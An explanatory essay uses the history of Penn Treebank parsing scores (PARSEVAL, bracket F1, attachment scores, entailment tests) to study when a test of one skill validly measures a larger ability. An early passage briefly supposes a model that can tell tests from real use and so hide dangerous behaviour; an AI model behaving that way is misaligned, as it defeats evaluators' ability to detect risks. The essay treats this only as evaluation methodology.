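# What treebank parsing teaches about testing AI systems by their component skills

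## How grammatical parsing came to stand for language understanding

Researchers often cannot directly test how capable or how dangerous an artificial intelligence (AI) system is, so they test a single skill and reason from the score. Grammatical parsing, the task of working out how the words of a sentence group together, offers one of the longest records for studying when a test of one skill tells us about a larger ability. For about twenty-five years, researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, judged progress towards language understanding partly by how accurately programs drew grammatical trees.

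A *component-skill proxy* is a test of one intermediate skill whose score people read as evidence about a larger ability or risk, called the *target*. *Construct validity*, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A mental arithmetic quiz may have high construct validity as a test of arithmetic but very little as a test of mathematical talent, so we can judge a test's construct validity only once someone has said what its score is meant to measure.

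Both kinds of target are common today. A developer uses a capability proxy when they test whether a model can fix single bugs in existing software and treat the score as evidence about whether it could do a programmer's job. An evaluator uses a safety proxy when they test whether a model can tell a test from real use and treat the result as evidence about whether it could hide dangerous behaviour. Safety evaluators may use such a result for *rule-out*, inferring that a danger is absent because the model lacks a skill the danger requires, or for *rule-in*, inferring that the danger is present because the model has that skill.

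### A stage on the way to understanding

Parse trees mattered because designers built language systems as a series of stages. A tagger labelled each word with its part of speech, such as noun, verb or preposition. A *parser* then assigned a grammatical structure to the tagged sentence. A third program turned the structure into a meaning, roughly who did what to whom, and a last one acted on the meaning. In the Air Travel Information System, a research task of the early 1990s, systems turned spoken English questions into queries to an airline database. A contribution to Stone and Levison's *CLiFF Notes* (1995), a yearly report from a language laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the task.

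In the Stanford dissertation *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* (1994), Magerman called parsing "a central problem to many natural language processing tasks". Two of its example commands show why the parsing stage looked indispensable. "Print the file in the buffer" and "Print the file on the printer" have the same parts of speech in the same order, but "in the buffer" identifies which file to print, while "on the printer" specifies where to print it. A system that attached "on the printer" to "file" would search for a file located on the printer.

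The design rested on what can be called the *pipeline assumption*, that any system that understands language must tag, then parse, then interpret, then act. If so, a parsing error damages every later step, and a better parser should eventually lead to a system that understands better. In *A New Statistical Parser Based on Bigram Lexical Dependencies* (Collins, 1996), the tagger that ran before the parser was right on about 97% of words. If its errors were independent, it would tag every word correctly in only 54% of twenty-word sentences. In practice, the tagger's errors did less damage than that figure suggests. When Collins gave the parser all of the tagger's guesses for each word, with their probabilities, instead of only the best guess, the share of correct phrases in the output rose only from 85.1% to 85.7%.

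Parsing was also practical to work on because researchers could test a parser without a finished language system. In *Statistical Decision-Tree Models for Parsing* (1995), Magerman wrote that "in the absence of an NL system" one could compare a parser's trees with trees that people had drawn. Magerman acknowledged that whether an accurate parser would improve any application that processes text "remains to be shown", and left the question to future experiments. The paper mentions that text processing was already moving away from parsing, because the parsers of the day did so badly on newspaper prose. Even people who built parsers thus held the pipeline assumption as a working hypothesis, and later systems came to do without a parser altogether.

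### Making the Penn Treebank

To score a parser, researchers needed a large stock of correct answers. A *treebank* is a collection of sentences whose grammatical structure people have marked by hand. The best-known English one is the Penn Treebank, whose first phase ran at the University of Pennsylvania from 1989 to 1992. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes its construction. By November 1992 the collection held about 4.9 million words with part-of-speech tags, and 2.9 million of those also had parse trees. About 1.17 million of the words with trees came from the Brown Corpus, an older balanced sample of American English, and 1.06 million came from Dow Jones newswire stories. The rest included scientific abstracts, bulletins on canning vegetables and passages of Mark Twain. The newswire stories, which became known as the Wall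 Street Journal portion, turned out to matter most.

Early in the project, the group asked four people with graduate training in linguistics to tag some texts by hand and to correct a program's tags on others. Correcting took 20 minutes per thousand words, while tagging by hand took 44. The annotators also disagreed less when correcting, on 4.1% of words compared with 7.2%. The group therefore had a program make the first attempt throughout the project, and the annotators corrected its output.

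The trees began as output from Fidditch, a parser by Donald Hindle. It produced one analysis of each sentence and left a phrase unattached wherever it could not determine where the phrase belonged. Most prepositional phrases, such as "on the printer", were left unattached because placing them nearly always takes knowledge that grammar does not supply. The annotators' main job was to join the pieces using a mouse. Marcus and colleagues estimated that five part-time annotators, working at 750 words an hour, could finish about 2.5 million words a year.

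That speed limited the detail. Annotators found it very hard to distinguish the phrases a verb requires from those that merely add information, so the group let them omit the distinction where it was unclear. Most of the trees were corrected once. The Brown Corpus trees also had a quick second reading, in which proofreaders caught gross errors but had no time to check, for instance, whether they agreed with where every prepositional phrase was attached. Some sentences had no single correct parse. In "a boatload of samurai warriors blown ashore 375 years ago", "blown ashore" could describe either the warriors or the boatload, and the annotators had a special notation for recording both readings.

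A treebank also needs a manual for its annotators. An *annotation convention* is a choice in the hand-made parses that follows this manual and does not change the meaning of the sentence. For example, the first Penn scheme attached the adverb to the verb phrase in "is probably ready" but to the whole sentence in "has probably left". This difference does not affect how readers understand "probably", and Marcus and colleagues listed it among the things they wanted to fix.

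Marcus and colleagues expected such collections to help with statistical models of grammar, formal theories of how written and spoken grammar differ, the study of intonation, and evaluating and comparing "the adequacy of parsing models". They open their paper by reporting a growing consensus that large bodies of natural text would bring rapid progress in the understanding of both writing and speech. But they present the treebank as material for that research, and parsers are the only thing they propose to evaluate with it. Mitch Marcus, who led the project, made an equally narrow claim in his entry for Stone and Levison's volume, describing the treebank as a standard for "the rigorous evaluation of some components of natural language understanding systems".

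Later readers often claimed more than "some components". Three decades on, *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing* (Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid, 2026) begins from the premise that parsing "plays a crucial role" in achieving "deep natural language understanding". The treebank's first users had noticed that a sentence's tree did not fully capture its meaning. Many asked for annotation identifying the logical subject and object of each verb, which the first trees did not provide, and the Penn group made that the aim of its second phase.

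To compare scores, researchers also had to agree on which sentences to use. The Wall Street Journal portion comes in 25 numbered sections, 00 to 24. Magerman trained a parser on sections 02 to 21, about 40,000 sentences, and tested it on section 00. Sections 00 and 01 were left out of the training set because a separate project was using them to study which expressions in a text refer to the same thing, and a parser trained on them would have had an unfair advantage in that project. Collins kept the same training sections and tested on the 2,416 sentences of section 23. Ten years later, McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006) called this split standard in *Effective Self-Training for Parsing*, and Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid still used it in 2026.

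### Scoring a tree

Researchers found it harder to agree on how to count parsing mistakes than on which sentences to use. At the start of the 1990s, every research group had its own grammar, and these grammars analyzed even the simplest sentences differently. Black, Abney and colleagues (1991), in *A Procedure for Quantitatively Comparing the Syntactic Coverage of English Grammars*, compared nine grammars' ideal analyses of three sentences and found only a handful of phrases common to all nine. Much of the difference was a matter of convention, such as whether to count a comma as a word or where to attach an auxiliary verb.

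To keep these habits from affecting the count, the procedure first deletes auxiliary verbs, "not", the "to" of infinitives, punctuation and a few other items from both the parser's tree and the hand-made Penn tree for the same sentence. It then removes any bracket that encloses a single word or nothing at all. Each remaining bracket marks a stretch of words as a phrase, and the two sets of brackets can be compared. *Recall* is the share of the hand-made brackets that the parser found. *Precision* is the share of the parser's brackets that are in the hand-made tree. A third measure, *crossing brackets*, counts the parser's phrases that overlap a hand-made phrase without either containing the other.

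Black and colleagues worked through the example "the prospect of cutting back spending". The standard tree has four brackets and the parser's tree has five, of which three match, so recall is 3/4 and precision is 3/5. The parser's bracket around "prospect of cutting back spending" crosses the standard bracket around "the prospect" because it includes "prospect" but not "the". The measures, which became known as PARSEVAL, ignored phrase labels because each group used its own. Magerman made them stricter by counting a bracket as correct only if its label also matched, which was fair for a parser that had learned the Penn labels.

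Researchers usually combine the two shares into one number, *bracket F1*, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R over the labelled phrases:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The harmonic mean stays low if either share is low, so a parser cannot score well by proposing very few or very many brackets. *Structured Tree Alignment for Evaluation of (Speech) Constituency Parsing* (Shi, Gimpel and Livescu, 2024) describes PARSEVAL as the standard metric in most settings.

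Take the sentence "the man saw the woman with a telescope", and suppose the context makes it plain that the man was using the telescope. The hand-made answer, which the field calls the gold tree, then attaches "with a telescope" to the verb. Suppose the parser attaches it to "the woman". In the notation of the treebank, where S is a sentence, NP a noun phrase, VP a verb phrase and PP a prepositional phrase, the two trees are:

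```
Gold:       (S (NP the man)
               (VP saw (NP the woman)
                       (PP with (NP a telescope))))

Predicted:  (S (NP the man)
               (VP saw (NP (NP the woman)
                           (PP with (NP a telescope)))))
```

The gold tree has six brackets: the sentence, the verb phrase, the prepositional phrase and the noun phrases "the man", "the woman" and "a telescope". The predicted tree has all six and one more, a noun phrase that covers "the woman with a telescope". Precision is 6/7, or about 0.86, recall is 1, and F1 is 12/13, or about 0.92. There are no crossing brackets, because the extra phrase fits inside the verb phrase. But the predicted tree is wrong about who had the telescope, the one thing in the sentence that a reader could easily get wrong.

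A second way of drawing grammar does without phrases and links each word to the word that governs it. Phrase trees convert into such *dependency links* quite mechanically. Collins used a small set of rules to pick the main word, or head, of every phrase; the heads of the other parts of the phrase then depend on that one. Converted in this way, the gold telescope tree gives these links, with each arrow running from a word to its governor:

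```
the → man         man → saw          saw → (root)      the → woman
woman → saw       with → saw         a → telescope     telescope → with
```

The *unlabelled attachment score* (UAS) is the share of words that the parser links to the right governing word. The *labelled attachment score* (LAS) counts a word only if the parser also names the relation correctly, such as subject or object. The mistaken parser links "with" to "woman" and gets the other seven words right, so its UAS is 7/8, or 87.5%. Its LAS is the same if it names those seven relations correctly. A forty-word sentence with one such mistake would have a UAS of 97.5%.

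### The scores from 1995 to 2026

Once researchers shared test sentences and a measure, they could compete to build the best parser. An early contest compared a parser that learned from trees with one that a linguist had written. IBM had spent about ten years on a grammar for the sentences in its computer manuals, and on a test set of 1,473 sentences its parser produced a tree without crossing brackets 69% of the time. SPATTER, which Magerman trained on a Lancaster University treebank of similar sentences, did so 76% of the time. From then on, treebanks were used to train parsers as well as to test them.

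SPATTER had a labelled precision of 84.5% and a recall of 84.0% on sentences of up to 40 words from section 00 of the Wall Street Journal text. Collins reran it on section 23 to compare it directly with his own parser. Scores rose above 90 over the next ten years. McClosky and colleagues reached 92.1 with a parser that also learned from its own analyses of 1.75 million unannotated sentences from the *Los Angeles Times*. They looked at which sentences had improved and were surprised to find that this extra training had not helped the parser attach prepositional phrases.

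Neural networks account for the rest of the rise. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) credits the 2018 parser of Kitaev and Klein with an F1 of 0.95, and Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid list later parsers. Those later parsers start from a general language model such as BERT or XLNet, already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and are then trained on the Penn trees. The choice of language model affects the score. A 2020 parser by Tian and colleagues scored 95.86 with BERT and 96.40 with XLNet.

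| Year | Parser | Bracket F1, % | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | SPATTER | 84.1 | Collins |
| 1996 | Collins, best version | 85.5 | Collins |
| 2005 | Charniak and Johnson | 91.0 | McClosky and colleagues |
| 2006 | McClosky and colleagues | 92.1 | McClosky and colleagues |
| 2018 | Kitaev and Klein | 95 | *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* |
| 2019 | Kitaev and colleagues, with BERT | 95.59 | Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid |
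| 2020 | Tian and colleagues, with XLNet | 96.40 | Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid |
| 2026 | Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid | 96.24 | Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid |

The 1995 and 1996 entries combine the published precision and recall for sentences of up to 100 words. Over the whole period, the gap to a perfect score shrank from about 16 points to less than 4, with nearly all of the improvement coming by 2020. The best figure in the 2026 comparison is six years old. The five highest-scoring entries from 2019 and 2020 are within 0.07 points of one another. That is about 30 phrases in 42,000, assuming section 23 has as many phrases per sentence as Magerman counted in section 00.

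A test is *saturated* when the best systems score near its ceiling and their scores no longer reliably distinguish them. A proxy is *obsolete* when its score no longer provides information about the target, which can happen even when systems still have plenty of room to improve on the test.

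## What the parsing score measured and what it missed

A bracket F1 of 96 means that a parser's phrases agree almost completely with those annotators marked by hand. The figure also depends on how the annotators drew their trees, which sentences they worked on and how the formula weights different mistakes, so it does not directly measure how well the parser has mastered English grammar. Parsing researchers began documenting these effects when scores were still between 80 and 90.

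### Why Penn trees were easy to match

In the mid-1990s Eugene Charniak built a parser that read only part-of-speech tags, not the words themselves. It used counts of how often each pattern occurred in the treebank to choose the most probable tree. It had to give "Print the file in the buffer" and "Print the file on the printer" the same tree, because their tags are the same. Yet on newspaper sentences of up to 40 words its unlabelled precision was 78.8% and its recall 80.4%, compared with 86.3% and 85.8% for Magerman's SPATTER, which did use the words. The comparison was not quite like for like, because Charniak's parser started from correct tags while SPATTER had to work out its own, though SPATTER also ignored punctuation, which helped its score. Manning and Carpenter made this comparison in *Probabilistic Parsing Using Left Corner Language Models* in 1997 and asked how such a crude parser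 could do so well.

Part of their answer was that precision and recall count decisions one at a time. Small error rates compound over a whole tree, as they do when tagging a whole sentence, so the share of fully correct trees is much lower than the score. Magerman's dissertation reports that, in the contest with IBM's hand-written grammar, the trained parser avoided crossing brackets on 78% of sentences, but only about 35% of its trees matched the human ones exactly. In *Parser Showdown at the Wall Street Corral*, Kummerfeld, Hall and colleagues (2012) later ran thirteen parsers and variants on section 23. The best had an F1 of 92.1 and got 44.9% of the trees entirely right.

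The Penn annotators also did not record which words belong together inside a noun compound. A "cable modem manufacturer" makes cable modems, while a "computer power supply" is a power supply for a computer, and working out these groupings takes some knowledge of modems and computers. The annotators put all the words of a compound side by side under one noun phrase, so a parser could match the tree for "a joint venture advertising agency" without using any knowledge of what such an agency was. They often treated lists the same way. In "chairman and chief executive officer" all five words sit at one level, and *Coordination Annotation Extension in the Penn Tree Bank* (2016) notes that such a tree does not reliably show where each joined item begins and ends.

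Penn trees also make it cheap to attach a prepositional phrase in the wrong place. When "with a telescope" describes a noun, the Penn scheme wraps one more noun phrase around the whole and leaves the inner one intact. Another common scheme nests the pieces more deeply, using N' for a noun and its modifiers without the article:

```
Penn scheme:     (VP saw (NP (NP the woman)
                             (PP with (NP a telescope))))

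Nested scheme:   (VP saw (NP the (N' woman
                                     (PP with (NP a telescope)))))
```

If the phrase belongs to the verb, a parser that attaches it to the noun adds only one wrong bracket under the Penn scheme. Under the nested scheme, it adds two wrong brackets, misses the one around "the woman" and makes a crossing-brackets error. The telescope sentence from the previous section, which scored 0.92 despite this mistake, would score 10/13, or about 0.77, under the nested scheme, even though the parser's mistake about the telescope is the same.

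### Trees that contradict each other

Conventions matter more because the annotators did not apply them uniformly. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Treebanks* (Dickinson and Meurers, 2003) describes a program that searches for these inconsistencies. The program collected every string of words that forms a phrase somewhere in the Wall Street Journal trees, found the other occurrences of the same string and compared the labels. For instance, "received its biggest jolt last month from Campeau Corp." occurs more than once, and "last month" is marked as a noun phrase in one tree but not as a phrase in another.

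The program found 34,564 strings with more than one annotation. Many of these are not errors, because the same words can play different parts in different sentences. Dickinson and Meurers narrowed the list to 6,277 distinct strings that had the same words on either side, and checked a random 100 by hand. They judged 71 to be annotation errors, which implies about 3,900 to 5,000 errors on the whole list. Some of the other differences followed from rules in the annotation manual. Annotators gave "interest" its own noun phrase in "back taxes, interest and civil fraud penalties" but not in "taxes, interest and penalties", because a one-word item gets a phrase only when another item in the list has a modifier. The manual also allowed two annotations in some cases. In "deliberately chewed and winked", the adverb could go inside the verb phrase or beside it.

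In *Further Developments in Treebank Error Detection Using Derivation Trees*, Kulick, Bies and Mott (2012) compared small pieces of tree in newswire from OntoNotes, a later collection that includes Wall Street Journal stories. Of 30,497 strings, 3,609, or about 12%, had conflicting annotations. Many of the conflicts concerned only a tag, such as whether "powered" in "high-powered" is a verb or an adjective. They also checked phrase labels separately and found another 859 strings, though about half of those cases came from a rule about possessives.

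OntoNotes also included nine copies of one short notice about company profits, and the annotators parsed each copy without realizing they were duplicates. *Consistency in OntoNotes* (jefftk, 2013), written by a former member of the project, compares the resulting trees. None of the notice's five sentences had the same tree all nine times, and one had six different trees. Annotators disagreed about whether "below" in "listed below" is an adverb or a preposition, whether to split "30-day" at the hyphen, and what a clause beginning with "where" modifies. Only the last of these disagreements could affect how a reader understands the sentence. The project had planned to do most of its annotation twice and settle any differences.

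Inconsistent annotation keeps a parser's expected score below 100%. The string "from a year earlier" occurs 76 times in the Wall Street Journal trees. Annotators made "a year" a noun phrase 68 times and left it without a bracket 8 times. If nothing else in the sentence shows which choice the annotator made, a parser does best by always drawing the bracket. Recall is then 68/68 and precision 68/76, so a parser that makes no mistake about English gets an F1 of 94.4% on this phrase. *Bagging and Boosting a Treebank Parser* describes the same effect in training, where Collins's system could learn any one of a set of conflicting trees by itself but could not reach 100% on the whole set.

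These counts mean that some of the last four points between today's parsers and a perfect score are annotators' errors, and that a parser can gain points by predicting those errors. They don't show where the ceiling lies for section 23, because they count strings, not brackets. *CAIT* (2026), which presents a parser for conversations between children and adults, has an example of each effect. With "grape juice", the parser followed the standard convention but the hand-made answer did not, so the parser was marked wrong. In the training data, annotators had labelled about 3.5% of possessive pronouns as determiners, and the parser learned to do the same in phrases like "his coffee".

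*English News Text Treebank* (Bies, Mott and Warner, 2015) revised the trees for all 49,191 sentences in the Wall Street Journal portion to match current annotation rules. But researchers can't directly compare scores on the revised trees with twenty years of scores on the old ones, and that comparison was the main reason for keeping a single test.

### Constructions too rare to move the average

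Even if the trees had been perfectly consistent, the average would still have had a problem. In "the paper which I wrote", the paper is the thing written, although "paper" comes before the verb. Linguists call this an *unbounded dependency* because any number of clauses can come between the two words, as in "the paper which she said he thought I wrote". A program that misses the connection fails to identify what was written.

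In *Unbounded Dependency Recovery for Parser Evaluation*, Rimell, Clark and Steedman (2009) tested parsers on 560 sentences, 80 for each of seven constructions of this kind. The questions among them came from a question-answering competition, and the other sentences from Penn trees outside the usual training sections. A parser earned credit for a dependency if it linked the right two words and identified the role, such as subject or object. The parsers used such different labels that Rimell and colleagues had to do much of the scoring by hand.

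Two of the five parsers, C&C and Enju, used grammars designed to represent these dependencies. Stanford was a typical treebank parser, and RASP relied on a hand-written grammar of tag sequences. DCU added the missing dependencies to the output of Charniak and Johnson's parser. The table gives the percentage of dependencies each parser recovered.

| Construction | Example | Share of Penn sentences | C&C | Enju | DCU | RASP | Stanford |
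|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause | the paper which I wrote | 1.4% | 59.3 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 16.5 | 22.0 |
| Reduced object relative | the paper I wrote | 2.8% | 62.6 | 65.9 | 41.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Subject relative clause | the instrument that measures depth | 7.4% | 80.0 | 82.1 | 56.8 | 53.7 | 74.7 |
| Free relative | I heard what she said | 1.3% | 72.6 | 76.2 | 46.4 | 17.9 | 64.3 |
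| Object question | What did you eat? | not counted | 27.5 | 32.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 41.2 |
| Right node raising | Mary saw and Susan bought the book | 1.2% | 49.4 | 47.1 | 40.8 | 34.5 | 45.4 |
| Subject of an embedded clause | the responsibility which the government said lay with the voters | 0.4% | 22.4 | 32.9 | 5.9 | 15.3 | 10.6 |
| All dependencies | | | 53.6 | 54.4 | 35.7 | 25.3 | 38.1 |

The best bracket scores at the time were above 90, but total scores on this test ranged from 25.3% to 54.4%, or up to 59.7% when C&C used a separate model for questions. The Stanford parser's score fell from 22.0% to 1.1% when the word "which" was left out. None of the five parsers identified "documents" as the object of "trust" in "a sheaf of documents both sides can trust". The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because this test measured only recall and only on hard cases, but readers could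 not tell from the headline score how badly the parsers did on those cases.

Suppose a construction turns up in 2% of sentences, with one unbounded dependency each time. Wall Street Journal sentences average about 24.5 words, so a thousand of them contain about 24,500 dependencies, of which 20 belong to the construction. A parser that got all 20 wrong would lose 0.08 points of attachment score. The six constructions with known frequencies add up to about 145 dependencies per thousand sentences, so a parser could miss all of them and still score above 99.

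Bracket F1 is even less sensitive. The Penn annotators inserted an empty marker in the tree where a displaced word belongs, but researchers usually delete these markers before training and scoring. Manning and Carpenter warned that the markers are the treebank's only record of unbounded dependencies. Once they are deleted, a tree can score 100 without showing what a word like "which" is the object of.

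Rimell and colleagues argued that a weakness on rare sentences can still be harmful. In their example, a system is asked "What do frogs eat?" and replies "Herons". Its users will not care how uncommon such questions are in newspapers.

Nivre, Rimell and colleagues repeated the test in *Evaluation of Dependency Parsers on Unbounded Dependencies* (2010) with MSTParser and MaltParser, two programs that produce dependency links directly. The parsers' developers had earlier reported English attachment scores of about 90% unlabelled and 88% labelled. On the seven constructions, MSTParser averaged 46.1% and MaltParser 46.4%, even with an extra program that inferred missing links by rule.

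Those nearly equal averages came from different strengths. MaltParser recovered 84.2% of the dependencies in subject relative clauses, against 78.9% for MSTParser, but MSTParser did better on subjects of embedded clauses, with 37.6% against 23.5%. MaltParser builds its tree step by step, so it can use a lot of information about what it has already built, but an early mistake can lead to later ones. MSTParser searches for the best whole tree but considers only a few neighbouring links at a time. A developer can't tell from a single average which parser suits which kind of sentence.

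Recent parsers have uneven skills too. *A generalized transition framework for identifying reduction domains in non-binary constituency parsing* (2026) compares six systems, all of which do worse on phrases with three or more parts than on simpler ones. About 74% of the phrases in its Penn test set have only one or two parts, and 4% have five or more. Its proposed change raised F1 on the largest phrases by up to 0.77 points, which would raise the overall score by roughly 0.03. *Linguistic Blind Spots of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that easy sentences are also over-represented in the Penn Treebank.

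### Text from outside the newspaper

Parsers did badly on object questions partly because of their design and partly because they were trained on newspaper text, which contains few such questions. C&C's score on that construction rose from 27.5% to 81.2% when it used a model trained on questions. When Nivre and colleagues added 3,924 questions to the training data of their two parsers, MSTParser rose from 13.8% to 41.2% and MaltParser from 16.2% to 31.2%.

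The same holds for whole genres. In 2009 Rimell and colleagues described it as well known that parsers trained on the Penn Treebank lose accuracy on other kinds of text, citing a 2001 paper by Daniel Gildea. Better parsers still had this problem. For *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (2025), Zhang, Hou and colleagues trained the Berkeley neural parser, Kitaev and Klein's 2018 system, on the usual Penn Treebank sections. Its F1 was 95.82 on newspaper text and 87.43 on a thousand sentences drawn equally from dialogue, internet forums, law, literature and reviews. The shortfall from a perfect score tripled, from 4.2 points to 12.6.

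Some of a drop like this can come from a different mix of sentences. Subject relative clauses occur in 10.1% of the Wall Street Journal sentences that Rimell and colleagues examined but only 5.7% of those from the Brown Corpus, so a parser's average score can differ between the two even if it handles each construction equally well in both. The mix cannot fully explain the neural parser's drop, because the parser also applied patterns from its training data less accurately outside newspaper text. Zhang and colleagues looked separately at these local patterns, such as a noun phrase made of an article and a noun. When the parser used one, it was right 96.2% of the time on newspaper text and 86.2% on the other five genres.

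### Mistakes that change the meaning

Bracket F1 gives every bracket the same weight, so a mistake lowers the score more when it disturbs more brackets. Kummerfeld and colleagues measured this with a program that repairs a parser's tree step by step until it matches the hand-made one, grouping the bracket errors that each repair removes. In the output of their best parser, a misplaced prepositional phrase caused 1.7 bracket errors on average. A phrase with the right words but the wrong label always caused two, because the parser's bracket counts as extra and the annotator's as missing.

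Label errors can be trivial. The phrase "maturity next Tuesday" occurs three times in the Wall Street Journal trees, and the annotators labeled "next Tuesday" a noun phrase twice and a prepositional phrase once. A parser that labels it a noun phrase every time makes two bracket errors where the annotators chose "prepositional phrase", although no reader would understand the sentence differently. A parser that gives the telescope to the wrong person changes the meaning of the sentence but makes only one bracket error.

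The same type of mistake can also produce very different numbers of bracket errors. In a sentence about a man "named chief executive officer of Applied in 1986", one parser attached "in 1986" to the company instead of to the naming. This counted as seven bracket errors because several layers of the tree separated the wrong attachment from the right one, not because the mistake was seven times as serious as the one about the telescope.

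### What the shared score was good for

Even so, a fixed test that anyone could run easily was a great improvement on each group judging its own grammar by its own standards. It meant that Kummerfeld and colleagues could compare fifteen years of parsers on the same sentences. F1 rose from 87.1 for the base version of Collins's 1997 parser to 92.1 for the 2006 parser of McClosky and colleagues. Some of the differences in score reflected real skill. Misplaced prepositional phrases caused 1.12 bracket errors per sentence in the lowest-scoring parser, compared with 0.60 in the parser that handled them best among the thirteen tested.

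The shared test also exposed claims that did not hold up. A program trained on examples outscored a grammarian's decade of work. A few years later, parser builders who credited their results to word statistics had to explain why Charniak's parser, which did not use words, scored nearly as well. Manning and Carpenter compared published scores for the same treebank and concluded that information about words was "at present only adding a little" to performance, although they complained that papers often left it unclear which of the PARSEVAL rules had been applied.

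How much the flaws matter depends on whether we want to rank parsers or to know how good they are. Flat noun phrases inflate every parser's score but mostly don't change the ranking, since no parser has to find the missing structure. The small penalty for attachment errors narrows the gap between a parser that is good at attachment and one that is not, and could reverse it if the second parser is slightly better at something else. Inconsistent trees lower every parser's score, which does little harm when two parsers are five points apart, but when the gap is a tenth of a point, the higher-scoring parser may simply have learned more of the annotators' habits.

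In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the neural parser and four prompted language models scored lower on new text but kept the same ranking. This is weak evidence that rankings carry over, because even the closest two systems were almost seven points apart on newspaper text. Two parsers that score 95.8 and 96.2 on the *Wall Street Journal* could still swap places on legal documents.

Rare constructions do change how the parsers rank. Charniak and Johnson's parser scored 91.4 in Kummerfeld and colleagues' comparison, about five points above either version of the Stanford parser. Yet DCU, which used Charniak and Johnson's trees, recovered fewer unbounded dependencies than Stanford did, partly because of DCU's own labelling rules. The ranking also depends on how the constructions are weighted. With the extra questions in training, MSTParser led MaltParser by 50.0% to 48.5% when all seven constructions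 counted equally. When Nivre and colleagues left out the questions and weighted the other six by their frequency in the treebank, MaltParser led by 66.9% to 63.4%.

Even on section 23, close rankings depend on what one counts. An older Berkeley parser, from 2006 and 2007, had an F1 of 90.1, slightly ahead of the 89.7 of Charniak's parser from 2000. But Charniak's parser got 37.3% of its trees completely right, compared with 36.6% for the Berkeley parser, so a developer who needed entirely correct trees would have had reason to choose Charniak's despite its lower F1.

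## Whether better parsers understood sentences better

The faults of the parsing score would matter less if parsers that scored higher also tended to understand sentences better. To check this, researchers needed a second measure of the same parsers that depended on what sentences mean. Some tested the parsers with questions that a reader can answer from a sentence's grammar alone. Others put one parser after another into the same working application and checked whether its results improved.

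### Asking questions instead of comparing trees

One sentence *entails* another if a reader can infer the second from the first. "The man with the hat was tired" entails that the man was tired, but not that the hat was. A program can get this right just by working out that "man" is the subject of "was tired", without knowing anything about men or hats. Yuret, Han and Turgut (2010), in *SemEval-2010 Task 12*, turned such pairs into a test called Parser Evaluation using Textual Entailments (PETE) and ran it as an open competition. They wanted systems to model people's natural ability to understand sentences "rather than their dubious competence in artificial tagging tasks".

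The format avoids many of the problems with annotation described in the previous section. Labeling a phrase as adjectival rather than adverbial rarely affects what can be inferred from the sentence, so no test question depends on that choice. The test works for any kind of parser, whatever its grammar.

The organisers ran several parsers on sentences from three sources to find hard questions. About half of the final items came from Rimell and colleagues' collection of unbounded dependencies, a third from the Brown Corpus, and the rest from a list of sentences that Charniak and Johnson's parser had handled badly. The organisers picked sentences on which at least one parser disagreed with the others or with the hand-made tree, ignoring differences that were only a matter of convention. They then took two words whose relation was in dispute and wrote a very short sentence about them, filling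 any gaps with "somebody" or "something". For example, the sentence "Mary was kissed" tests whether a parser has found the object of the verb in "John kissed Mary".

Five untrained workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, answered each question. The organisers dropped workers who agreed with the hand-made trees less than 70% of the time, and kept a question only if at least three of the remaining workers had answered it and all of them agreed. This left 367 questions, about half of the original set. The organisers gave 66 to the competitors for development and kept 301 for the test. A program that always answered "yes" would score 51.8% on the test.

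Seven teams entered 20 systems, and 12 of them beat that baseline. The best, from the University of Cambridge, answered 72.4% correctly.

### Six parsers on both tests

The organisers also tested six well-known parsers. They trained each one on the usual Wall Street Journal sections, converted its output to dependency links where necessary, and passed the links to the same question-answering program. The program parsed both sentences, found the main words of the short one, and answered "yes" if those words were connected in the same way in the long one. Yuret and colleagues printed the results next to each parser's unlabelled attachment score on section 23. The ranks are added here.

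| Parser | Entailment accuracy, % | Rank | UAS, % | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 68.1 | 1 | 91.2 | 4 |
| Stanford | 66.1 | 2 | 90.2 | 5 |
| Malt | 65.5 | 3 | 89.8 | 6 |
| Charniak | 64.5 | 4 | 93.2 | 1 |
| Collins | 63.5 | 5 | 91.6 | 3 |
| MST | 59.8 | 6 | 92.0 | 2 |

The three parsers with the highest attachment scores came last on the questions. Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this. It is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For n systems whose two ranks differ by d, the formula is:

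ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

The absolute rank differences in the table are 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 4. Their squares add up to 56, so ρ = 1 − 336/210 = −0.6. Yuret and colleagues did not calculate this correlation, but they remarked that parsers with comparable attachment scores differed significantly in entailment accuracy.

With only six parsers, two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 24% of the time, so the result doesn't show that better parsing makes understanding worse. Some of the ranks also depend on a few answers. Stanford, in second place, got only eight more questions right than Collins, in fifth.

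The choice of questions may have affected the order too. The organisers looked for sentences that parsers got wrong, so the test provides little evidence about the ordinary sentences that make up most of section 23. Charniak and Johnson's parser, which had the best attachment score but finished fourth, may have been at a particular disadvantage because about a sixth of the items came from a list of its own failures. Still, the table shows that a parser with a lead of one to three points in attachment score didn't always give better answers to hard questions about who did what.

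### The program between the parse and the answer

A parser does not answer questions, so every PETE score also depends on a program that turns parses into answers. *Cambridge* (Rimell and Clark, 2010) describes the winning program. It parsed both sentences with the C&C parser and usually answered "yes" if every subject and object relation in the short sentence also appeared in the long one. A few extra rules handled changes of wording, for instance by treating the subject of a passive verb as its object.

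Rimell and Clark checked how much these rules contributed to the errors. When they replaced the parser's output on the 66 development items with correct grammatical relations, the program still got six answers wrong, for an accuracy of 90.9%. With the real parser it made 22 mistakes. They traced 17 of these to the parser (nine involved unbounded dependencies), four to the rules, and one to a question that arguably needed more than grammar. The program also got some answers right for poor reasons. It correctly inferred "He would wake up" from a longer sentence even though the parser had analysed "would wake up" wrongly in both, because it checked only that "he" was the subject of "would".

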